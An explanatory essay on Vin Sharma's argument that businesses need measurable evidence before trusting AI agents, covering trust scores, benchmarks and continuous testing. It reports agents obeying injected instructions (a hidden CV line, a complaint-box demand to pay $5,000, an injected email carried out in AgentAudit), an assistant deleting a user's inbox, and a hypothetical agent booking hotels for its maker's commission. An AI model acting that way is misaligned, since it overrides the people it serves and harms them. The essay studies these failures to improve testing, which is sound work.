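# Vin Sharma on measuring whether AI agents can be trusted in business

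## Vin Sharma's argument and the claim that distrust holds back deployment

Vin Sharma is the co-founder and chief executive of Vijil, a California company that sells software for testing and protecting AI agents. He argues that businesses keep agents away from important work because nobody can give them evidence that the agents will do the job properly, resist attack and do limited damage when they fail. He adds that such evidence goes out of date, so testing has to continue for as long as an agent runs. Because Vijil sells the tests, Sharma sees the problem closely but also has a commercial interest in his diagnosis of it.

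Sharma spent most of his earlier career on the systems that AI products run on. According to a biography at MLconf, a machine-learning conference, he worked on Linux and operating system security at Hewlett-Packard Enterprise, led the development of cloud platforms for AI and analytics at Intel, and then became general manager for machine learning systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. In Mayfield's *Practical AI* (2024), he describes leading the AWS team for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies today's language models. The host of Tech Talks Daily's *Building Evidence Based Trust for AI Agents With Vijil* (2026) says he led engineering at SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running machine-learning models. After AWS, he ran engineering at Foursquare, a location-data company. In *AI Agent Security Firm Vijil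 Raises $17 Million*, the trade journalist Ionut Arghire reports that senior AWS leaders founded Vijil in 2023 and that the company had raised a total of $23 million by November 2025.

An LLM agent is software that uses a large language model, the kind of program that powers chatbots, to choose and carry out actions toward a goal that a person has set. For example, an agent with access to a payment system can issue a refund, rather than just explain the refund policy as a chatbot would.

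That access makes agents worth attacking. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions where an agent will read them, so that the agent follows them. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling a screening agent to rank that CV first. Developers defend agents with guardrails, filters or rules that check or block an agent's inputs, outputs or actions while it runs. They also practise red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. In the Mayfield account, Sharma complained that defenders put most of their effort into filtering prompts and outputs and paid little attention to the model itself.

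### The argument in premises

Sharma has made his case piecemeal since 2024. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Agents act with discretion. They interpret a goal, decide under ambiguous conditions and then do something about it.
2. In consequential work a failure is costly, sometimes costlier than everything the agent saves.
3. Demonstrations, public benchmarks and hired red teams do not show that a particular agent is fit for a particular job.
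4. Businesses will therefore hold agents back from such work until somebody can measure how far an agent deserves trust there.

Not all of this is in Sharma's own words. The Mayfield text is an edited, first-person account of his remarks to technology executives, published on the website of a venture firm that invests in Vijil. Press releases quote him directly, but only a sentence or two at a time. Vijil's 2024 Substack post is unsigned, so it counts as the company's view. Staff at Alchemist Accelerator wrote its *Influencer Series* (2025) after an interview with him (they spell his company "Vigil"), and the Tech Talks Daily page is the podcast host's summary. Nearly all of these sources contain the same few ideas, so it is reasonable to attribute the ideas to him, though not every phrase.

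An agent uses discretion, while a payroll program applies rules that its programmers wrote down and a tester can check one at a time. An agent told to refund any customer with a fair complaint has to decide what counts as "fair", and it may decide differently for two customers who word the same complaint differently. Sharma therefore asks, in the podcast host's paraphrase, whether an agent will stay loyal to the interests of whoever delegated the task.

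People already delegate to other people, who also have discretion, but Sharma argues that humans have had a lot of practice at this. When the company came out of stealth in July 2024, Vijil (2024) quoted him as saying that humans have spent four million years of genetic evolution and 400,000 years of cultural evolution learning to judge each other, whereas agents are new and "must earn our trust starting with a deficit". The evolutionary figures add little to the argument. His point about what he called metrics and mechanisms is more useful. A firm that hires an accountant can check a licence, telephone a former employer and watch the first few months of work, but at the time it had no comparable routine for an agent. A year later, in ngrok's *How Vijil built a trust layer for my first AI agent* (2025), a blog post from a partner company, he said that agents are neither machines nor people,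 so our habits for trusting either do not carry over.

Alchemist Accelerator illustrates the consequences of failure by contrasting a consumer who shrugs at a mislabelled photo with a hospital whose system misdiagnoses a patient. In Vijil's own, milder examples from 2024, chatbots had recommended a competitor's product, invented an airline's refund policy and made up legal cases. Those failures were mostly embarrassments, and the chatbots could only produce text. The premise gets stronger as agents gain the power to act, and it is strongest where their actions can't be undone.

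### What he has against demonstrations, benchmarks and consultants

Most of the detail here comes from the launch release and the Substack post. In the post, Vijil claimed that AI teams had three options, all bad: pay outside red-team consultants, run benchmarks, or settle for "vibe checks", where someone tries the agent for a while and forms an impression.

Vijil criticized benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. It said that most academic benchmarks have little to do with what businesses do. The questions are public, so they leak into new models' training data, and a high score may then reflect memorized answers. Running a single benchmark with open-source tools could take days and cost thousands of dollars. Vijil also said that commercial testing services measured whether a model did its task but not its reliability, security or safety.

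The complaint about relevance matters most for Sharma's argument. In the Mayfield account, he describes a bank's chatbot that can read customer records but cannot change them. The bank needs to know that the chatbot will follow bank policies, keep personal details private and not recommend other brands. No general exam covers that. Yet the same Substack post lists MMLU-Pro, a public multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, as Vijil's own measure of correctness. In 2024, then, the company used a public benchmark as one part of its evaluation and objected to relying on it alone, which is a more defensible position than the slogan that benchmarks are broken.

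The case against consultants is weaker. Vijil objects that they "cannot scale" to the number of agents that businesses will run. That may well be right, but it concerns price and quantity. A red team that spends two weeks attacking one hospital's scheduling agent produces the job-specific evidence that Sharma wants, for that agent at that time. Findings from both red teams and automated tests will become outdated as the agent changes.

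Alchemist Accelerator describes pilot projects that impress executives but fail when they face audits, security reviews and compliance rules. The host of Tech Talks Daily retells an analogy Sharma had for this by August 2026. Engineers show that a bridge is safe by calculating its load, its tolerance and the conditions under which it would fail, and by supplying test results, rather than by staging an impressive demonstration. By this analogy, agents doing consequential work should be held to a comparable discipline.

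The comparison with bridge engineering is hard to fault as a standard for what buyers should ask for, but it is weaker as an assurance that anyone can meet that standard. Bridge engineers can use a mature theory of materials to calculate how a beam will behave under a load that nobody has yet put on it. Testers of agents have no such theory. They can report how an agent behaved on the inputs they tried, but an attacker can look for one they did not try.

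### Whether distrust is what holds agents back

The conclusion that distrust holds businesses back is a claim of fact, and Vijil's best-known evidence for it comes from a customer. In its November 2025 funding announcement, Vijil quoted Michal Nowak, senior vice president of engineering at SmartRecruiters, a company whose customers use its AI in hiring. He said Vijil "helps us ship AI agents in six weeks instead of six months" and also lowered compliance costs. Nowak is one satisfied customer quoted in a press release, without details of how many agents he meant or what else changed in the meantime. Even if his account is accurate, it describes a delay, and he did not claim that the agents would never have launched without Vijil. His other remark is stronger evidence. He said SmartRecruiters' own enterprise customers demand verification before they let AI into hiring, and a seller has no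 obvious reason to invent a demand that slows its sales.

Vijay Reddy, a partner at Mayfield, made the broadest version of the claim in the same release. He said that most enterprises are experimenting with agents, that only a small fraction are scaling them, and that "the biggest barrier is trust".

Reddy is right about the numbers. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people at all levels of their organisations in the summer of 2025. PPC Land reported that 23 percent said their organisation was scaling an agent system somewhere in the business, and another 39 percent said it had begun experimenting. McKinsey's next survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), ran from 4 May to 8 June and drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations. According to ITPro, about two in ten respondents said they had reached the scaling phase with agents across their organisation, and a similar share said so for software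 coding agents, compared with 47 percent for chatbots. Figures for single departments are lower, and IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives 12 percent for IT, 11 percent for knowledge management, 10 percent for software engineering and 3 percent for manufacturing.

The 2025 figure covers agents anywhere in the enterprise, while the 2026 survey reports coding agents separately, so the two years together probably don't show a standstill. Both surveys also depend on what employees believe about their own firms.

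Reddy's explanation is much less well supported than his numbers. Journalists covering the 2026 survey identified money as the obstacle. *Companies' financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (FM magazine, 2026) reports that operating costs constrain AI use at several companies, and that most enterprises have yet to see the gains turn into earnings growth. This finding is about AI in general, and most of the organisations still planned to spend more. Eight in ten respondents told McKinsey that AI had made them personally more productive. But a finance director who sees more productive staff, a larger computing bill and flat earnings has a reason to go slowly that is unrelated to trust.

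Another possibility is that agents often do not help much. *AI & Humans*, an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, describes managers who add agents to human teams and find that they ignore instructions, return pointless results or waste time on tasks that older and simpler systems handled just as well. This explanation overlaps with Sharma's. An agent that does not follow instructions is unreliable in his sense of the word, and a manager who drops it could truthfully say in a survey either that it brought no benefit or that she did not trust it. One way to tell the two explanations apart would be to see whether a firm that obtained good evidence about an agent then gave it more to do. SmartRecruiters is the closest example, but it is only one case.

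Another obstacle is integration, the work of connecting an agent to a company's data and systems. On the same podcast that hosted Sharma, Oded Nagel, whose company CTERA sells data-management software, said AI projects remain stuck in pilot mode because of unstructured data, with files scattered across offices and cloud services and nobody sure who may see what. Rehan Jalil of Securiti.ai, who spoke alongside Sharma at the Mayfield event in 2024, also put the need to find and control company data first, and his firm sells tools for that. Each executive named an obstacle that his own company's product addresses. They may all be right, since a project can stall for several reasons at once, but a vendor's word is weak evidence of which reason is the biggest.

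Another explanation for low deployment draws on Sharma's own view, reported by Alchemist Accelerator, that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short term and underestimate its long-term effect. If that holds for agents, low deployment a few years in is to be expected, with or without a way to measure trust.

### Coding agents, and a narrower version of the claim

Plenty of firms deployed agents without waiting for an agreed measure of trust, which counts against the strong version of the argument. McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances* records that software engineering at technology companies had the highest agent use of any combination of industry and department in the 2025 survey, at 24 percent. Schneier, who calls coding agents "not yet trustworthy", describes on Schneier on Security how researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors,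 Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms for files that websites publish for language models to read. On 120 of the sites, such a file pointed to a software package or domain name that nobody had registered, so anyone could claim the name and put harmful code behind it. The researchers claimed a handful themselves, with packages that would contact their server from any machine that ran them. According to Schneier's headline, coding agents are installing unknown code on corporate networks, so companies can hardly be keeping them out.

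Individuals have been even less cautious. In early 2026 a personal assistant called OpenClaw, which managed calendars, email and files, went viral. Fortune (2026) reported in March that, within weeks, security researchers had found more than 30,000 exposed copies on the internet, and an AI safety researcher at Meta had watched it delete her inbox before she could stop it. Its popularity suggests that many users did not start out distrusting agents. The founders of JetStream Security, the startup Fortune was profiling, drew the opposite conclusion to Sharma's. They believe companies need help because they are deploying agents too fast.

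In March 2026 Vijil wrote that many enterprises could not move agents from pilot to production because they lacked "hard evidence" that the agents would withstand attacks and follow company policy. In April, announcing a new chief scientist, Vijil wrote that the use of agents was growing faster than organisations' ability to govern them in business-critical roles. Both claims can be true if they describe different work. Firms may be rapidly adopting agents for tasks where mistakes do little harm while keeping them out of tasks where mistakes would be serious.

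Coding fits that reading fairly well. An engineer can review an agent's code before it goes live, automatic tests catch many of the errors, and a team can usually reverse a bad change. Because the firm checks the code, it does not have to trust the agent very much. This is consistent with Sharma's premise about costly failure, but it also shows that a business can use agents without measuring their trustworthiness at all if checking the output costs less than doing the job by hand.

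The claim that distrust holds back deployment is easier to defend when limited to regulated and high-stakes decisions, which is also closer to what Sharma has usually argued. Alchemist Accelerator reports that he recommends today's AI for lower-risk uses while firms develop sturdier systems for regulated ones. The article adds that 78 percent of enterprises are interested in deploying AI and only about one in five have done so in regulated environments, but it gives no source for either number. Intellyx's *Vijil* (2026), a brief by an analyst firm that did not count Vijil as a client, offers better support. It suggests that companies may consider an agent too unpredictable to execute trades or recommend treatment, while the same agent, with guardrails and good data, could help with financial analysis or diagnosis. The McKinsey figures for 2025 are consistent with this, since the use that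 stood out in healthcare was knowledge management, at 14 percent, which carries much lower stakes than prescribing. A June commentary in Fortune (2026) likewise predicts that banks, hospitals and government agencies will feel the need for independent evidence most.

These are judgements and indirect signs, not counts of the high-stakes decisions that firms have handed to agents or refused to hand over. Even the narrow claim is wrong if it means that firms do not deploy agents for such decisions at all, because hiring is a high-stakes decision and, by Vijil's own account, SmartRecruiters ships agents for it. It fits this case better to say that firms deploy agents later, and only after somebody has checked them. In regulated work, testing cannot remove all of the delay. A bank may have to explain to a regulator why it refused a particular loan, and a record of ten thousand correct decisions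 does not provide that explanation.

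## Defining trust in an agent and turning it into a score

Sharma defines trust as a bet on delegation. In 2025, ngrok quoted him as saying, "We expect the reward of delegation to exceed the risk of betrayal."

Suppose an agent settles refund claims for a shop. It saves $4 of staff time on every claim, and each claim it gets wrong costs $200. The shop saves money as long as the agent makes fewer than one mistake in fifty claims. If a mistake costs $2,000, the limit drops to one in five hundred. An agent with the same error rate in two shops can therefore deserve trust in only one of them. Tests can estimate the error rate, but the business has to supply the savings per claim and the cost of a mistake.

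Sharma makes a similar point on Tech Talks Daily, using the example of a gardener. Trusting him with your lawn doesn't mean you should trust him to babysit your child. A tester likewise has to judge an agent for a particular task, with particular users and powers.

### Three properties and the question of loyalty

Sharma proposes testing an agent's reliability, security and safety. Reliability is whether the agent performs its assigned task correctly, which for the refund agent means paying valid claims and refusing the rest. Security is whether it keeps its integrity under hostile conditions, such as when a customer writes in the complaint box that the agent must ignore its limits and pay $5,000. Safety is whether the damage stays contained when the agent fails. A daily cap on refunds would help contain it.

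The definitions of reliability, security and safety overlap. ngrok's version of reliability covers abnormal as well as normal conditions, while the Tech Talks Daily summary puts "noisy" conditions under security. Safety is the hardest of the three to test by sending an agent prompts and grading its replies, because the refund ceiling is in the payment system and the replies won't show whether it works. The tests Vijil listed in 2024 included checks for profanity, hateful speech, stereotypes and bias, which concern the text a model produces. None of the listed tests measured how far damage would spread.

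The word "betrayal" in the definition implies more than failure. For example, a software travel agent might book a hotel because the hotel pays the agent's maker a commission. The traveller still gets a room on the right dates and within budget, nobody has attacked the agent, and there is no accident to contain. The agent could therefore pass all three tests while serving somebody else's interests.

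*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of how people judge an AI assistant, describes a standard framework for trust with three parts: ability (whether the trustee is competent), integrity (whether it is principled) and benevolence (whether it is oriented toward the interests of the person trusting it). Of Sharma's three test areas, reliability corresponds fairly well to ability. He also uses the word integrity, under security, but to mean that an attacker has not subverted the system. None of the three areas matches benevolence, which is close to what he calls loyalty.

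He can address part of it with the scheme he recommends for governing agents, which consists of personas, purpose and policy. Personas are the people and attackers who may deal with the agent, purpose is its legitimate task, and policy defines what it may and may not do. For the refund agent, the personas might include an honest customer, one who exaggerates and a fraudster with a stolen receipt. Vijil has built some of this into its product. According to API Evangelist's *Vijil Diamond API*, an independent profile of the company's testing interface, a custom test combines an agent with personas and policies.

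For high-risk systems, Sharma would start by prohibiting everything the policy does not explicitly permit, then convert the written policy into deterministic rules, which give the same answer every time. "No refund above $100 without a manager's approval" is easy to convert, while "Refund customers who have a fair complaint" is not, so the agent uses its discretion there. These rules limit what a disloyal agent can do, but they don't show whose interests it serves within those limits.

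Loyal Agents, a joint project of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and the Consumer Reports Innovation Lab, aims to test loyalty directly. The Stanford lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* proposes having one language model judge other agents' behaviour, using a Loyal Agents Handbook and specific scenarios. The team also plans to build simulated environments to test the judge, and a neutral rating service that would tell users what level of legal duty, such as care or loyalty, an agent meets. These are still plans, so they don't yet show that anyone can measure loyalty well.

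The comparison raises the question of whom an agent should be loyal to, which Sharma's phrase "the person or business delegating the task" leaves open. The bank in Sharma's 2024 example does not want its chatbot to recommend other brands, but a customer who would be better off with another bank's account might call the chatbot disloyal for not mentioning it. Vijil's tests can check loyalty to the bank if the bank has written down what it wants. Checking loyalty to the customer would require a different policy and probably a different client.

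### A credit score with eight parts

In the March 2024 Mayfield account, Sharma described the output of Vijil's tests as a trust report and a score, similar to a person's credit score. It had eight dimensions, and Vijil tested competence alongside them because improving one quality can harm another. For example, training a model to be more robust may make it less accurate.

An executive in the audience asked how Vijil weighed the dimensions against each other. Sharma answered that it used a weighted mean. If s₁ to s₈ are the results and w₁ to w₈ the weights, the score is

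(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈).

The weights were equal when the product shipped, and he expected customers to change them to suit their own uses.

The analogy with a credit score is limited in two ways. A credit score estimates only whether a borrower will repay, and lenders can compare it with what borrowers later did. Sharma named no comparable outcome that a trust score predicts. Also, when customers set their own weights, their scores can't be compared across companies. That is a reasonable trade-off, because the measure has to suit the job, as the gardener example shows.

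Vijil later used fewer than eight dimensions. In July 2024 it grouped its tests under four headings: performance, reliability, security and safety. In a release that year about its work with Google, it listed privacy as a fifth. ngrok's 2025 article listed only reliability, security and safety, and API Evangelist's overview of the company lists the same three for the current Trust Score. Some of the missing dimensions probably became tests under the remaining headings. In the ngrok trial, for instance, a request for the GPS coordinates of employees' phones seems to have counted towards security, though it also concerns privacy.

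It is unclear whether the score is still a weighted mean, because neither the description of Vijil's public Python client nor the API Evangelist profile includes a formula. The client lets users choose test suites and a sample size, and its example runs suites called "ethics" and "hallucination" with a sample size of five.

### What an average hides

The formula matters a lot when an agent is strong in most respects and weak in one. An example is an agent that scores 95 on seven dimensions and 30 on the eighth, compared with one that scores 87 on all eight and another that scores 30 on all eight.

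| Scoring rule | Seven at 95, one at 30 | 87 on all eight | 30 on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean with equal weights | 86.9 | 87 | 30 |
| Mean with the weak dimension's weight tripled | 75.5 | 87 | 30 |
| Weakest dimension only | 30 | 87 | 30 |

Under equal weights, a buyer cannot tell the lopsided agent from the consistently decent one. Missing the difference is serious if the 30 is for resisting prompt injection and the agent can move money. Tripling the weight of the 30 shows that there is a problem but not what it is, and it helps only a buyer who guessed the right dimension beforehand. If the buyer triples the weight of one of the 95s instead, the score rises to 88.5. Scoring by the weakest dimension makes the 30 impossible to overlook, but the agent then looks no better than one that is bad at everything.

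Merging dimensions also changes the score. Suppose a tester groups the eight dimensions under three headings, averages the scores within each heading, and then averages the three results. If the 30 shares a heading with two 95s, that heading scores 73.3 and the agent scores 87.8 overall. If it shares a heading with only one 95, the heading scores 62.5 and the agent scores 84.2. The agent is the same in both cases, and a buyer who looks at the three sub-scores doesn't see the 30 in either. Vijil may not calculate its headings this way, but the example is a reason to ask how it does.

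More careful weighting cannot fully remove the difficulty. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that, for any weighted mean with positive weights on at least two dimensions, one system can outrank another while being worse on the dimension that matters most. If system A scores zero on that dimension and full marks on the rest, it loses only that dimension's weight, so it outranks a system B that scores slightly below A's total on every dimension. With eight equal weights, A gets 87.5 and beats a B that scores 87 throughout.

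The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, published a real example in 2025, a table of results on TrustLLM, a benchmark that covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness. Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and GLM 4, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, tied for the highest total, at 0.64 out of 1. GLM scored higher on fairness (0.61 to 0.43), while Claude scored higher on privacy (0.60 to 0.52) and ethics (0.90 to 0.82). A company choosing a model to screen job applicants would want to know about the fairness gap, which the total hides. Readers also can't work out the totals by averaging the six columns. For OpenAI's o3, the average is just under 0.60 but the printed total is 0.61, and rounding can't explain the difference. TrustLLM tests language models rather than agents, but combining scores for agents raises the same arithmetic problem.

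### Capping the score

Several research groups still use a single score but have changed the formula so that good results elsewhere cannot hide a serious failure. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that checks records of an agent's behaviour against its instructions. AgentPex computes a weighted average and caps it at the lowest score on any critical check. If an agent completes a booking that it should have refused, the check on the final state becomes critical. *Claw-Eval* (2026) multiplies the rest of the score by the safety score, so zero for safety means zero overall. An agent with 30 percent for safety and 95 percent for everything else would get 28.5 percent, assuming the other weights add up to one.

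*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) tests a cap on five models and gives enough detail to show its effect. The project, carried out under an internship programme of India's IT ministry, places an agent in simulated settings such as a bank or an email inbox and records each step it takes. Ten modules then grade the record from 0 to 100 on matters such as whether the agent kept to the user's instructions, chose the right tools and reported their output faithfully. Instruction integrity and tool correctness each carry 15 percent of the total, and security carries 8 percent.

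At that weight, an agent with zero for security and full marks elsewhere would get 92 without the cap. The cap limits the total to 30 if security, faithfulness to tool output or execution integrity scores 29.9 or lower. A small drop in one of these scores can therefore sharply lower the total. With full marks on the other nine modules, a security score of 31 gives a total of about 94.5, and a score of 29 gives 30. Nag and colleagues acknowledge that their weights still need calibrating against evidence.

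Each model ran once on each of nine tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 95.1, GPT-5 80.6, the Indian model Sarvam 105B 57.6, Llama 3.3 70B 45.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 22.6. The gap between the top two comes almost entirely from two tasks on which GPT-5 hit the cap. On the other seven, GPT-5 averages 95.0 and Claude 95.6. With only one run per task, bad luck could account for some of the overall gap between them.

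Claude Sonnet 5 also graded every run, including its own. Nag and colleagues disclose this as a limitation. It doesn't prove that the model favoured its own runs, but they could easily have checked by using a second judge model.

AgentAudit also labels behaviour in words, and the labels sometimes conflict with the scores. On the email task, which hid an attacker's instruction in a message, Claude scored 91 with the label "Unsafe_Compliance", meaning it understood and carried out the malicious instruction. GPT-5 scored 30 with the label "Safe_by_incompetence", meaning it avoided harm only because it failed to understand the task. A buyer who saw only the scores would pick the model that, according to the label, obeyed the attacker. The labels may be wrong, since both models also received "Unsafe_Compliance" on a trip-planning task that contained no attack. Either way, a buyer would want someone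 to check what the agents did.

### The agent that did not read the test

Even a perfect formula can't produce a valid score if the tests measure the wrong thing. The clearest example is in the 2025 article by Joel Hans, head of content at Vijil's partner ngrok.

Hans had built his first agent with the help of an AI coding tool. The agent read the latest changes to a software project and explained to product and marketing staff why they mattered to users. He worried that it might leak business secrets or make things up, so he connected it to Vijil's tests through a temporary web address. The test prompts ranged from a question about the capital of France to a request to summarize everything the previous user had asked.

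The agent scored 97.56 for security, which Hans found suspiciously good. Vijil's report also explained individual failures, including one involving a request about employees' GPS coordinates. The agent had replied with something unrelated instead of obeying or refusing. This led Hans to check his own logs, and he found that his code was discarding everything Vijil sent and running the agent on its default prompt each time.

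He changed the code so that the model received the incoming message as background context, followed by the agent's real task. The security score fell to 95.51. The drop reassured Hans because the agent was now at least receiving the tests.

The first score was accurate but useless, because an agent that never reads a message can't be tricked by it. AgentAudit's label "safe by incompetence" fits this agent. Since it ignored every input, its answers on the tests it passed were presumably as irrelevant as the answer that counted as a failure. The grading could not reliably distinguish an agent that resisted an attack from one that had not noticed it.

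This is a problem of validity, which is whether a test measures what its users think it measures. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends that practitioners first specify what a score should mean, then look for anything that prevents the evaluation from supporting that meaning. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes software that does some of this checking after a benchmark has run. The software examines the step-by-step record of how the agent got its result, reruns the grader, and reports any discrepancies next to the original score, whereas Hans did a rougher version of these checks by hand.

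His second score also deserves some caution. The agent normally reads a project's history of changes, so an attacker would most naturally hide instructions in the note that a programmer attaches to a change. Hans mentions no test that did this. Vijil's messages arrived through a channel that Hans had to add to the agent's prompt so that the tests could reach it. The 95.51 may be a fair result for that channel but is little evidence of how the agent would handle attacks through its normal input.

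Averages are also a poor guide to security. An agent's weak spot may come up in only one of a hundred conversations with honest customers, but a fraudster who finds it will exploit it repeatedly.

Vijil's product still did fairly well in the trial. The main score was misleading, but the explanation beneath it helped a beginner find a fault he hadn't known about.

### A number or a profile

Many researchers would rather report the components of trust separately than combine them into one score. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use twelve metrics, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, to measure what Sharma treats largely as one property. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which rising accuracy scores would not show.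 The detail matters for consistency, for example, because an agent that succeeds nine times in ten will get five out of five right only 59 percent of the time if its attempts are independent.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) likewise recommends reporting a profile, with its uncertainty, instead of a single pass mark. Hans's scores had two decimal places but no margin of error, so he could not tell whether a two-point drop was more than chance variation.

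Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) reject a single score most explicitly. In *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, a survey of systems in which agents with different owners hire and pay one another, they want evaluators to report "a multidimensional trust profile instead of a single trust score". They argue that the things one might trust differ in kind. Proof of an agent's identity does not show that anyone authorized its action, and authorization does not show that its information was correct. Their argument is somewhat weaker for Sharma's score, because a whole network has more separate things to verify than one company's refund agent.

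Sharma has a decent reply to much of this. Customers can change the weights, and he agreed in 2024 that a large company's administrators might want to favour particular dimensions as a matter of policy. Customers can also build tests around their own personas and policies, in addition to the tests for the hundred or so common attacker goals that he said apply to nearly any agent. When asked why anyone should trust the trust score, he said that customers can see the measures, the individual prompts and the responses. A buyer who reads all of these already has a profile of the agent, and the single score is an added convenience.

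The reply works for buyers who read the details. An executive with forty agents to approve will be tempted to read only the forty overall scores, which is presumably why a company would offer a single score for each agent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* sensibly suggests using a composite score only to rank systems that have already met every essential requirement. With a minimum of 80 on each dimension, the agent with seven 95s and a 30 is rejected, whatever its average. The buyer still has to choose the minimum, and a shop that loses $2,000 on a bad refund should set it higher than one that loses $200.

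## Why he says testing must continue after deployment

A test score describes an agent as it was on the day of the test. Sharma raised this problem in 2024, when he told the executives at the Mayfield event that he didn't think "there will ever be a situation where you're done with the evaluation". He wanted a red team that attacks and a blue team that defends to work together, adapting to new attacks as they appeared. He was talking mainly about development. His group at AWS had made security checks part of building a model, and he wanted them to start even earlier, during the model's design. The tests also had to run fast enough not to delay a release.

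By August 2026 he was putting as much weight on what happens after launch. According to the summary on Tech Talks Daily, evaluation cannot stop when an agent enters production, because models, integrations, data, users and outside conditions all change. Such changes are ordinary for the refund agent. Its supplier might replace the language model with a new version. The shop might connect the agent to delivery records, then open in a second country where customers have different legal rights. Fraudsters might share tips. After any of these changes, the agent or its job is slightly different from the one tested last month.

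Sharma also warns that an agent may drift away from its original purpose, which is the vaguest of his reasons. An agent is unlikely to drift if its model, instructions and data all stay the same. It could drift if, for example, it carries forward a memory of earlier conversations, or if its instructions go through a string of small edits that each looked harmless.

### The cycle that Vijil sells

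Sharma's company sells its answer as three connected modules, which Vijil described in March 2026 when it launched the last of them.

Testing starts with Diamond, which builds custom tests from the agent's profile, users and policies. For a refund agent with a $100 limit, the tests might include an honest customer with a $90 claim and a fraudster who splits a $300 claim into three. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) independently supports tailoring tests in this way. It found that attacks designed around an agent's policy were more effective than generic attacks, which underestimated how easily a malicious user could get round the agent.

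Dome works while the agent is running and uses the test results to set guardrails. If the agent fell for the split claim in testing, Dome might block a third refund on the same order. Dome also lets the business observe what the agent does in real use, and the resulting records are called production telemetry.

Darwin learns from the telemetry and proposes changes to the agent's instructions, configuration or source code. Developers review the proposals, apply the ones they accept and test the agent again. Their review matters for security as well as quality, because the telemetry includes whatever attackers typed, and Darwin could learn the wrong things from it without human oversight.

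Anuj Tambwekar, Vijil's founding machine learning engineer, presented much the same cycle in *The Trust Lifecycle for Safe, Secure and Reliable AI Agents* at the software conference QCon AI in Boston on 1 June 2026. Vijil sponsored the session. In his abstract, he argues that "point-in-time audits fall short as failures emerge and attacks evolve". He also promises to show how signals from production can improve an agent "without regressions", meaning without breaking something that used to work.

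### What a thousand clean tests establish

Even if nothing about the agent or its job changes, one round of testing leaves a lot of doubt about how often the agent fails. An agent with a true failure rate of p passes all of 1,000 tests with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent. If the agent passes them all, the tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than about once in 330 attempts. But an agent that fails once in 1,000 attempts would still have a 37 percent chance of passing every test.

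If that agent then faces 5,000 hostile attempts, the expected number of successes is 5,000 × 0.001, or five. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 percent.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to cause a failure. Applying the test result to real use also assumes that the tests resemble that use and that the grader detects every failure. These assumptions are doubtful even without an attacker. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* covers five agent configurations on 108 tasks. Depending on the configuration, between 18 and 46 percent of tasks moved between score bands over five runs, so a single pass can be luck. A recorded pass can also be unsound, since only 22.6 percent of 84 recorded passes met all four of the researchers' checks.

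Attackers adjust their wording after each reply and reuse whatever worked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their policies. A little over 62,000 attempts (roughly 3.4 percent) succeeded. But when the researchers used a subset of the attacks, a single try produced violations in 20 to 60 percent of the behaviours they tested, and ten tries brought most models close to 100 percent. The 3.4 percent rate therefore greatly understates how often someone who starts with a good list of attacks would succeed.

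Further testing helps if the agent stays the same. Ten rounds of 1,000 different tests without a failure would lower the 0.3 percent limit to about 0.03 percent. But strictly speaking, the count starts again each time the developers change the agent. A shop that accepts a fix from Darwin every Monday and runs 1,000 tests every Tuesday never gets below 0.3 percent for the agent it is using. A small edit probably leaves most of the agent's behaviour unchanged, so the older results keep some value, but this arithmetic can't be used to work out how much. Sharma is right that a changed agent needs new tests, though an agent that is constantly being improved may never build up a long test record.

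### What attackers and defenders have found

The closest independent support for Sharma comes from Microsoft, whose red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 AI products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) conclude that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 language models. Because a repair can introduce new risks, they think continual attack and defence may be more effective than a single round of red teaming. This approach is close to Sharma's pairing of red and blue teams, but the evidence for it is Microsoft's experience rather than a controlled comparison.

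They also aim to make attacks unprofitable, a more modest goal than proving that a system deserves trust. If a trick against the refund agent takes two days to find and yields $100 before a cap stops it, few fraudsters will bother. They partly agree with Vijil on automation, since Microsoft found fully manual testing impractical at its scale and built a tool to help. But they warn against using such tools to remove people from testing, because deciding which risks matter and inventing new kinds of attack still require human judgement.

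A later contest tested whether attackers run out of ideas. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes three weeks in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken both. For each model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts. Some of those successes reused one trick, so the steady rise doesn't mean that contestants kept finding separate flaws. Many successful attacks failed when the researchers replayed them on the same models, which is another reason not to treat one blocked attack as strong evidence that a model is safe.

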